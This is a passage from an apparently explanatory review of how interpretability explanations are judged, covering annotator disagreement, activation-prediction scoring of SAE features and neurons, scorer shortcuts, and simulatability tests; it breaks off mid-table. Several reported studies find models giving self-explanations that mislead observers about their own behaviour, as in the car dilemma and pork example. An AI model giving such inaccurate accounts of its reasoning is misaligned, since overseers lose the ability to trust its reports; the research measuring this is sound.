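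For developers who do want to predict the distribution of labels, *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using six metrics. Two simple methods did best across the metrics. One trains on every annotator's label separately, and the other trains on soft labels, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label. Kurniawan and colleagues also designed new metrics based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a category, so that a comment can be 0.6 abusive. Training models directly on these metrics worked less well than the two simple methods, but one of the new metrics, a soft version of the F1 score, was among the best for evaluating models.

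This is a good reason to keep individual labels instead of only the majority's choice. It is weaker evidence that the distribution of labels is the right target, since Kurniawan and colleagues picked datasets and metrics with label variation in mind.

Soft labels can also help when there is only one right answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting wrong labels from the benefit of keeping the split among annotators. In one set of comparisons, replacing the original image labels with a new majority vote raised accuracy by 1–4%, and replacing the majority vote with soft labels added roughly another 4–6%. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with very reliable labels, almost all the gain came from the soft labels. Whoever wrote a digit presumably meant a particular one. If half the annotators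 read a 4 and half read a 9, the split is useful information about the handwriting, but it doesn't make both answers true. So we can't use the success of soft labels in training to decide whether disagreement is error or a difference of view.

### Separating noise from interpretation

One first step in separating error from a difference of view is to ask the same annotators to label the same items again. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with the same outlook should also differ on about a quarter of the items. Only disagreement above that level needs to be explained by a difference between the annotators.

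Chew and colleagues built a statistical framework to separate the causes. The label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on the shared meaning of the item, $\mu_j$, and on four sources of variation:

| Source | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the item | $\beta_j$ | In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", it is unclear what can talk. |
| An annotator's stable tendencies | $\rho_i$ | Someone without medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false every time. |
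| Passing circumstances | $\sigma_{ijt}$ | A distracted annotator gives an answer that she wouldn't give again. |
| Interpretation | $\delta_{ij}$ | Two people consistently draw the line for "offensive" in different places. |

Stable tendencies and differences of interpretation are easy to confuse, because both persist when annotators repeat the task. Chew and colleagues give the example of an annotator who believes that sarcasm is offensive but keeps failing to notice it, so her labels are consistent but wrong by her own standard.

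They tried the framework on a dataset called VariErr, which concerns natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and reason made sense, without being told whose it was. Chew and colleagues modelled the probability that judge $k$ would accept what labeller $i$ had written about item $j$:

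$$\text{logit}\,P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u_i^{\text{labeller}} + u_k^{\text{judge}} + u_j^{\text{item}} + u_{ik}^{\text{pair}}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and each $u$ term raises or lowers the odds of acceptance. The diagnostic compares how much these terms vary. If a task has a single truth and some items are hard, the variance between items should be far larger than the other variances. If annotators each have their own truth, the variance between labellers and between labeller–judge pairs should be far larger than the variance between items. A large variance between pairs means that certain people consistently find each other's reasoning sensible, or consistently don't.

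| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Most annotations passed, with a typical acceptance probability of about 0.90. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth.

Two further analyses support them. In the first, an error was any label other than the consensus label, the one with the most favourable judgements. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, those for which annotators had accepted more than one label. Some of that difference is built in, because the same judgements determine both the consensus and which pairs are ambiguous. In the second analysis, an error was a reason that the annotator herself later rejected. The odds of such an error were lower on ambiguous pairs, at 0.68 times those on other pairs. Annotators who departed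 from the consensus on ambiguous pairs apparently tended to stand by what they had written.

However, the results in the table above are more mixed than the conclusion. Under the diagnostic's criteria, if individual truths exist, the labeller and pair variances should be far above the item variance, but they are 0.02 and 0.23, far below the item variance of 0.94. The largest variance is between judges, and a strict judge may reject more reasons of every kind without reading the sentences differently. The 16 pairs also include each annotator judging her own work, so the pair variance could partly reflect people finding their own reasoning sensible. Four people are also a very small sample for estimating how much people differ.

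Finding that disagreement depends more on the annotators than on the items doesn't show that several answers are valid. Dawid and Skene also expect annotators to differ in stable ways, but they treat the differences as error rates. Two people might agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common, or because experts form one group and novices another. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their diagnostic as evidence for label variation, not proof of it.

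Deciding whether disagreement on a particular task is error or a difference of view requires evidence about why annotators chose their labels. For "Nice try, grandpa", researchers could tell the annotators who wrote the comment and to whom. If the four who found it acceptable had assumed that a grandson wrote it, and they change their answer when they learn that a stranger did, the original split came from missing context. Researchers could also show each side the other's reasons. Annotators who had overlooked something should change their answers, while those with a different standard should mostly keep them. Checking whether the same people split the same way on new comments about age would also help.

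Even when annotators disagree consistently and after careful thought, some of them can be mistaken if the question is about a fact, as in the vitamin D example, but not if it is about their own reactions. So the developer's choice of question partly decides whether disagreement counts as error or as a difference of view. Röttger and colleagues made this choice when they gave one group of annotators detailed guidelines and asked another for personal opinions.

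### More comments or more annotators

A team's view of disagreement also affects how it should spend its labeling budget. If it can afford 1,000 labels, it could ask one person about each of 1,000 comments, or 100 people about each of 10 comments.

Small panels are unreliable on comments that divide annotators. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment abusive, a random panel of five has about a 32% chance of producing a majority for "acceptable". A test set with five annotators per comment would then label nearly a third of such comments "acceptable", and the majority labels alone would not show that this had happened.

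Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off with a simulator based on real datasets. It generates labels and two artificial models, one of them worse by design. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a test could detect the difference at the usual level of statistical significance ($p < 0.05$). For one setting of how much the models differed, the results included these:

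| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels (annotators per item) | Total variation: total labels (annotators per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, with annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related tweets: whose point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets: job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

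For accuracy, it was usually best to cover many items with one or two annotators each. A single label is unreliable for any one comment, but over thousands of comments the better model still scores higher. The tweets about job changes, which have 12 possible labels, were an exception. For total variation, the best results came from dozens or more annotators per item, because one person's label gives almost no information about how a population divides.

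In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the customary three to five annotators per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. They add that about 1,000 labels can be enough if the team divides them to suit the metric.

The direction of this advice is more convincing than the exact numbers. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 annotators per comment covers about eight comments. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but a real comment model might fail mainly on sarcasm, and eight comments might not include any sarcastic ones. The best number of annotators also depends on the goal. At the same budgets, one to eight annotators per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation. The tweets had only five annotators each, so the figures for hundreds of annotators extrapolate well beyond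 the original data. Pandita and colleagues did not test other patterns of model error, and they could not afford to collect new labels to check the simulation.

A team that wants to find out whether disagreement in its task is error or a difference of view needs labels collected for that purpose. Chew and colleagues recommend having the same annotators label overlapping sets of items, repeating some of the judgements, and recording information about the annotators. If annotators label each item only once, the team can't tell whether they would give the same answer again, however many annotators it uses.

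### Explaining a decision on a split comment

Suppose the comment model gives "Nice try, grandpa" a 0.95 probability of being abusive, and an explanation method highlights "grandpa". The six annotators who called the comment abusive highlighted the same word. The four who called it acceptable highlighted "Nice try", which they read as friendly banter.

The single-truth view requires settling the correct label first. If the comment is abusive, the explanation should be compared with the highlights of the six annotators who labeled it abusive, and the other four annotators' highlights show only what misled them. If the comment is acceptable, the model made a mistake, and a good explanation should help someone find its cause. Matching the majority's highlights would not then count in the explanation's favor, since the majority made the same mistake.

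On the label-variation view, the model's choice of "abusive" was not a mistake. An explanation needs to show why the model gave that label a probability of 0.95 when people divide 60 to 40. Pointing to "grandpa" explains only part of that. A fuller explanation would also cover how the model handled "Nice try" and why it gave the friendly reading so little weight.

The two views also lead to different scores for the model's explanation. If a researcher merges all ten annotators' highlights into one rationale, that rationale contains all three words, and the explanation "grandpa" gets an IoU of 0.33. The same explanation gets 1 against the six annotators' rationale and 0 against the other four's. The merged rationale is the worst reference of the three, because it combines reasons for opposite labels and none of the ten annotators would give it as their own. Scoring the explanation against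 each group's rationale separately at least shows which group the model resembles.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't change what happened inside the model. If "grandpa" raised the score, it did so whether or not people agree about the comment. Disagreement therefore makes it harder to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but doesn't directly affect judging whether it is faithful. It can still make the model's output harder to interpret. A probability of 0.6 might mean that the model has learned that readers disagree about such comments, or that it has detected weak signs of abuse and is uncertain. These possibilities call for different explanations, and the annotators' labels aren't enough to determine which is correct. Xu and Jurgens list interpretability methods that account for disagreement as an open challenge.

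## Judging a feature's explanation by how well it predicts activations

Under the prediction standard, researchers can test a description of a feature without asking annotators about the text. If a feature responds to insults, someone who knows only the word "insults" should be able to guess which new comments activate it. Researchers compare those guesses, which usually come from an LLM judge, with the model's actual activations. The correct answers come from the model rather than from human labels, so a 6–4 split among annotators doesn't affect them.

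### Predicting the strength of each activation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for single neurons. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model than the GPT-4 that did the explaining:

1. GPT-4 reads passages along with one neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
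2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees only the explanation and some other passages, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that the activations are first put on a simple scale, with negative values set to zero and the rest converted to whole numbers up to 10. If $a_t$ is the actual activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average, the score is

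$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The table below shows how well two descriptions of the invented "insults" feature might predict its activations on five comments. It uses one number per comment instead of one per token to keep the arithmetic short.

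| Comment | Actual activation | Predicted from "insults" | Predicted from "words common in abusive comments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot." | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Happy birthday, you old bastard." | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| "I am a gay man." | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| "I'm sure you did your best, as always." | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "The bus leaves at nine." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "insults", the formula gives $56/\sqrt{88 \times 78} \approx 0.68$. For the description based on vocabulary, it gives $89/\sqrt{88 \times 92} \approx 0.99$. The better description scores higher, and nobody had to decide whether the birthday greeting was an insult. But if the test had left out "I am a gay man", "insults" would have scored 0.95, so the scores depend heavily on which texts the researchers include.

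Researchers can't test an explanation only on random texts, because most neurons and features are inactive on most text. They usually mix the passages that most activate the neuron or feature with some random ones.

Most explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored badly. OpenAI reported, in an announcement with the same title as the paper, that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, about one in 300. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15. Human-written explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. One possible reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short phrase can cover.

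Later automated descriptions caught up with human ones. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wrote descriptions by hand for some of them. The human descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.15, because the model and the simulator were both different. The automated descriptions also had an advantage, because the method wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

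### Asking only whether the feature is active

Simulation is expensive, and for SAE features it asks for more detail than researchers usually need. A typical feature is inactive on almost everything, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a description as a classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating. Two of their tests are now common:

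- In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole passage, and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage have marks around them, and the model answers whether the marked tokens are what the description is about.

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items that the scorer accepts and the share of negative items that it rejects:

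$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{positive}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{negative})\big).$$

Always answering "yes" earns 0.5, as does guessing.

Given the description "insults", a scorer might accept the first two of the five comments and reject the rest. The feature is active on three, so the scorer accepts 2/3 of the positives and rejects both negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. In fuzzing, the birthday greeting could appear with a mark on "bastard", which the scorer should accept, or on "birthday", which it should reject. If the mark is on "gay" in "I am a gay man", the scorer will wrongly reject it.

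Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right words but misses the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The narrow description will miss some activating passages in almost any test. The broad one will look perfect unless the test includes passages like "the bus stop", which are rare among randomly chosen non-activating passages.

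The broad description can also do well in simulation. The same GPT-4 explanations do much worse under a stricter rule. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) required a neuron to be active on all the strings that fit its explanation and on no others, and found high error rates even among the GPT-4 pipeline's most confident explanations. In a separate test, those explanations also poorly predicted what happens when researchers intervene on the neuron.

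### A label that sounded right and scored 0.01

The best argument for judging explanations by prediction is that it can refute a description that people would accept. Choi and colleagues examined one neuron that was highly active on a notice to shareholders, a software bug report, a Russian passage about sets of data and an Italian one about black holes. The description "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" sounds like a fair summary of these texts, but it scored 0.01. Another candidate, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

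Agreement with annotators probably could not have produced this result, because hardly anyone asked to highlight the important part of a shareholder notice would pick the letters "ab". The odd description scores higher on the prediction test because it matches the neuron's odd behaviour.

The test is also cheap enough to run on every feature in a large SAE. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, scoring a million features by detection or fuzzing would cost $125 with GPT-4o mini, compared with $4,700 for simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. That is high enough to use them for finding bad descriptions in bulk, though the three tests are not interchangeable.

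Explanations are scored against the feature's measured activations rather than human labels, but the score still depends on how the scorer interprets words such as "insult". If the scorer applies the word differently from the reader, a description can score well and still mislead the reader. Whether automatic scorers agree with people therefore has to be tested separately.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

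A high score is evidence for an explanation only if the scorer needed the explanation to get it. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested this on data from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of features and their scores. The main sample was 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The language models that scored those runs reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens, without using the explanations, reached 0.969.

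The rule works because of how the software places the marks:

- In a positive item, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that item.
- In a negative item, it marks a fixed number of tokens, $n$, equal to the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up.

Many tokens are weakly active, so they count towards $n$ but are not marked in the positives. On average, the negatives had 3.6 marks and the positives 1.9. In one run, every negative had two marks and every positive had one, so counting the marks was enough to classify all 25 items correctly.

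Chen gave the rule the value of $n$, which a scorer would not have but could partly work out. Under a second rule, the answer is yes for any item with fewer marks than the largest number in its run. In Chen's preregistered test on 500 new features, this rule reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of 27 runs for a Gemma model, it had no clear advantage. The original runs did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. Chen also ran a fixed version of the scoring software on all 2,030 stored runs, and it produced the same marks on every item.

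There is a simple limit on what counting can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of the number of marks in positive and negative items. Then any rule $g$ that looks only at that number satisfies

$$\text{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big),$$

where TV is the same total variation that measures the distance between a model's prediction and a split among annotators. If positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, TV is zero and counting does no better than chance.

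Chen used this to build a fairer test that drew the negatives' marks from the same distribution as the positives'. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. A Llama model, one of the original scorers, got 0.861 on the rebuilt original items, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the fairer test. So this scorer had apparently not been counting marks, although counting them could have produced a score of 0.838.

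Other test sets contained different cues. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones have their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting activity on the ninth token and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 without any information about the feature. In the files that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL, the five most activating passages for each neuron come first. For 400 of those neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. GPT-4's input did not include the order, so it can't have used this cue. Still, the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from identifying the most activating passages, without knowing which words in them matter.

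Chen tested whether a scorer can use the explanation itself by cutting new 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. With the real explanations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations of 49 features. When Chen gave each feature another feature's explanation, the correlation was 0.013. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The correlations with the real explanations are modest, but they depend almost entirely on having the right explanation.

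Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAEs or explanation methods, and Chen did not show that any published ranking is wrong. Features that scored well on the stored passages also tended to score well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.732. In the one published comparison of two SAEs that Chen could rescore, the larger SAE had led by 0.03, and matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. This is weak reassurance, because when Chen tested the ranking test by planting a position cue in about half the features, it did not detect the cue in any of 200 attempts.

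### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Even when the scorer uses the explanation, a high score may not mean that the model learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random parameters. The random models can't produce a sensible sentence, but their features got fuzzing scores close to those of the trained models, especially at larger model sizes.

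This seems to happen because random layers still preserve some information about the words that go in. The word "small" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and a feature later in the network can respond to what remains of it. In one partly randomised network, a feature's strongest activations were all on "small". Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which each word entered as new random numbers every time it appeared, so features had nothing consistent to respond to, and fuzzing scores were close to chance.

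The high scores for the random networks are valid as measures of prediction, since an explanation like "the word 'small'" may predict very well when such a feature is active. But a high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model uses. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features were more abstract, while in the random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few words. The average fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

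In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version had a frozen random encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active. Another had a frozen random decoder, the part that rebuilds the activation. In a third, the decoder could learn but had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

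"Random" is a little misleading here, since every version still learned something. With a frozen decoder, for example, the encoder was still trained. The result shows that researchers could hold a large part of an SAE near random values with little effect on the score, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing useful.

Researchers can also raise scores by choosing what to explain. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started with random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL and adjusted them to make GPT-4's explanations fit better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explanations may be accurate, but the researchers were searching for directions that were easy to explain, whether or not the rest of the model uses them.

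### When one description fits a hundred features

A description can also predict a feature's activations well without distinguishing it from other features. The 722 expert-labelled features that McCann re-examined had only 235 distinct labels, and 101 of the features were labelled "plural nouns". More than four in five features shared their label with at least one other.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the average label provides 6.65. The loss is therefore 2.85 bits, which is the information needed to pick one feature out of about seven ($2^{2.85}$).

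How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Any of the 101 features will do for someone who wants to know whether a model distinguishes plural nouns at all, but not for someone who wants to switch off one particular feature. Knowing which layer the feature is in helps, since the same concept may well recur from layer to layer, but it isn't always enough. For example, ten features labelled "she" were all in the same part of the same layer.

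Detection and fuzzing can't reveal the problem, because they test a description against one feature at a time. Suppose the comment model has one feature for insults to people's intelligence and another for insults to their looks, both labelled "insults". If each test consists of comments that activate the feature and random harmless ones, the label gets a perfect score for both features, even though it doesn't distinguish them.

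McCann proposes testing the description against the feature's closest neighbours. Let $t^+$ be a text that activates the feature but not its neighbour, and $t^-$ a text that does the reverse. The scorer $J$ reads the description $E$ and estimates the probability that each text activates the feature. The discrimination score is how often it puts them in the right order:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = P\big(J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big),$$

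averaged over several neighbours. Given "You're an idiot" and "You're ugly", a scorer with the description "insults" has no reason to prefer either, so the score will be about 0.5. "Insults to someone's intelligence" should score close to 1. McCann has not tried this on real features, and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many calls to the scorer as ordinary detection.

A proposal that takes less compute is to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share it. That seems too harsh, because a "plural nouns" feature with a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009 even though its description is just as true as before.

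### What to compare a score with

Chen's minimum requirement is that a scorer with the real explanation should beat the best rule that ignores explanations, on the same items, and that with a shuffled explanation it should not. If $S_{\mathcal G}$ is the score of the best such rule, $e$ is the real explanation and $\tilde e$ is a shuffled one, then

$$\text{score}(e) > S_{\mathcal G} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_{\mathcal G}.$$

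The 0.838 on Neuronpedia doesn't meet the first condition, even though the scorers may have judged the explanations well. Researchers can fix this by matching the marks and cutting passages at random points. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting separately how well the predictions pick out tokens *within* a passage, which a rule that only identifies the right passages can't do.

To show that a feature reflects something the model learned, researchers need to run the same procedure on a randomised network and find that the trained one does clearly better. They also need to test the description on neighbouring features to show that it identifies this feature in particular.

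A low score also needs a control, because the problem may be the description or the feature itself. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test features without using descriptions. They show a person or a language model five passages, four of which activate the feature, and ask which is the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time on average across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. If people can spot the odd one out for a feature whose description scores badly, there is a pattern that the description missed. If they can't, a better description may not exist, or at least not one that people could work out from those passages.

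The choice of texts matters for all of these comparisons. For the "insults" feature, random harmless comments would be too easy. The test should include polite cruelty, friends swearing at each other and people mentioning that they are gay, because "insults" and "words common in abusive comments" make different predictions about those comments. It should also include comments that activate the feature only weakly. EleutherAI found that explanations written from only the examples that activated a feature most strongly tended to be too narrow, and testing on the same kind of examples would not reveal this.

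## Judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model

A moderator could have a description that predicts exactly when the "insults" feature is active and still not know which comments the model will flag, since the rest of the model might barely use that feature. Most people who want an explanation care about which comments get flagged. For them, it makes sense to call an explanation correct if people who have it predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who don't. Researchers call this property simulatability.

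This standard has several advantages. As in tests on activations, nobody has to label anything, and an explanation of a mistaken flag can score as well as an explanation of a justified one. The same test works for highlighted words, similar examples and written reasons. The standard also fits an everyday idea of understanding, in which a moderator who can predict which comments the model will block understands it better than one who merely finds the explanations convincing.

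### Early tests with people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later researchers have usually changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output.

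*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) added controls that earlier experiments lacked. In the study, 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews or guessed people's incomes from personal records. Each student made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Half of the models' outputs were wrong, so students could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

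Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped the students predict the model in any test. LIME, which lists the most influential parts of an input with a weight for each, raised their accuracy on the income data by 11 points. A method that showed a similar example raised their accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

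Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. People studied images along with a model's answers and heat maps of the regions that mattered to those answers, made by one of six methods. They then predicted the model's answers to new images without heat maps. The score was their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without heat maps. The best method scored 1.34 on a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, and 1.13 on a model that classified leaves. None of the methods helped people predict a model that often confused two species of fox.

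Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would help. Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox heat maps failed because they showed which parts of the image the model used but not what features it detected there. Learning that the ear matters helps an observer little without knowing which ear shape goes with which kind of fox.

Language models can explain themselves in words, which might solve that problem. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanations to predict its other answers. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it was not hard to find. Across a set of yes/no questions, the answers people inferred from such explanations matched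 the model's about 80% of the time, and more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

### Measuring the gain

Suppose that a language model moderates comments and explains its decisions. The full test, with a baseline, works like this:

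1. The model reads "You're an idiot" and flags it.
2. It explains that the comment contains a word people often use as an insult.
3. A researcher chooses an altered comment, "I'm such an idiot."
4. An observer sees the original comment, the model's decision and the altered comment, but not the explanation. She predicts that the model will let the altered comment through, because the writer is only insulting himself.
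5. She reads the explanation and predicts again. Now she expects a flag.
6. The researcher runs the model on the altered comment. If the model flags it, the explanation has turned a wrong prediction into a right one.

The researcher repeats this for many comments and compares the observer's accuracy with and without explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

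$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the observer gets 80 of 100 comments right without explanations and 86 with them, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of her errors. The same six-point gain from a baseline of 50 gives an NSG of only 0.12. If her accuracy falls from 80 to 76, NSG is −0.20. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is very high, since getting just one more comment right, from 98 to 99, gives an NSG of 0.50.

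Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes/no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. For each altered question, the researchers picked another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs of realistic cases. Five other language models acted as observers.

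Every model's explanations helped on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG between 11% and 37%). The gains varied a lot by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

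Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whether or not it came from the model in question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
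| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small, since around nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. A high NSG is therefore weak evidence that a model produced its explanation by introspection. The explanations could still be true, because models that give the same answer may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

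### Human observers and LLM judges

The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. Its 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

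The explanations made people much more confident but hardly any more accurate. Some of the volunteers' notes suggest why. Volunteers could use an explanation if it stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but otherwise they sometimes relied on a detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

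LLM judges gained much more than the volunteers, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Part of the gap may exist because the judges could apparently decline to predict, while the volunteers had to guess. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by getting it to answer more often.

The judges were also poor stand-ins for these volunteers, matching their predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). But they had told their annotators to predict only what followed logically from the explanation. Ordinary users don't follow this rule, so better predictions by an LLM judge are not good evidence that users would predict better too.

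### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported much less favourable results on a harder kind of question. They ran models on prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had an investigator model look for surprising behaviour and test edits to the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min) and wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

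The researchers turned each experiment into a claim to test observers on, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They kept a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

They first tested three tools that read a model's activations: activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations; natural language autoencoders (NLAs); and a list of active SAE features with their descriptions. An observer read the conversation and the claim, could use one of the tools up to five times, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The table shows how often each observer gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

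| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
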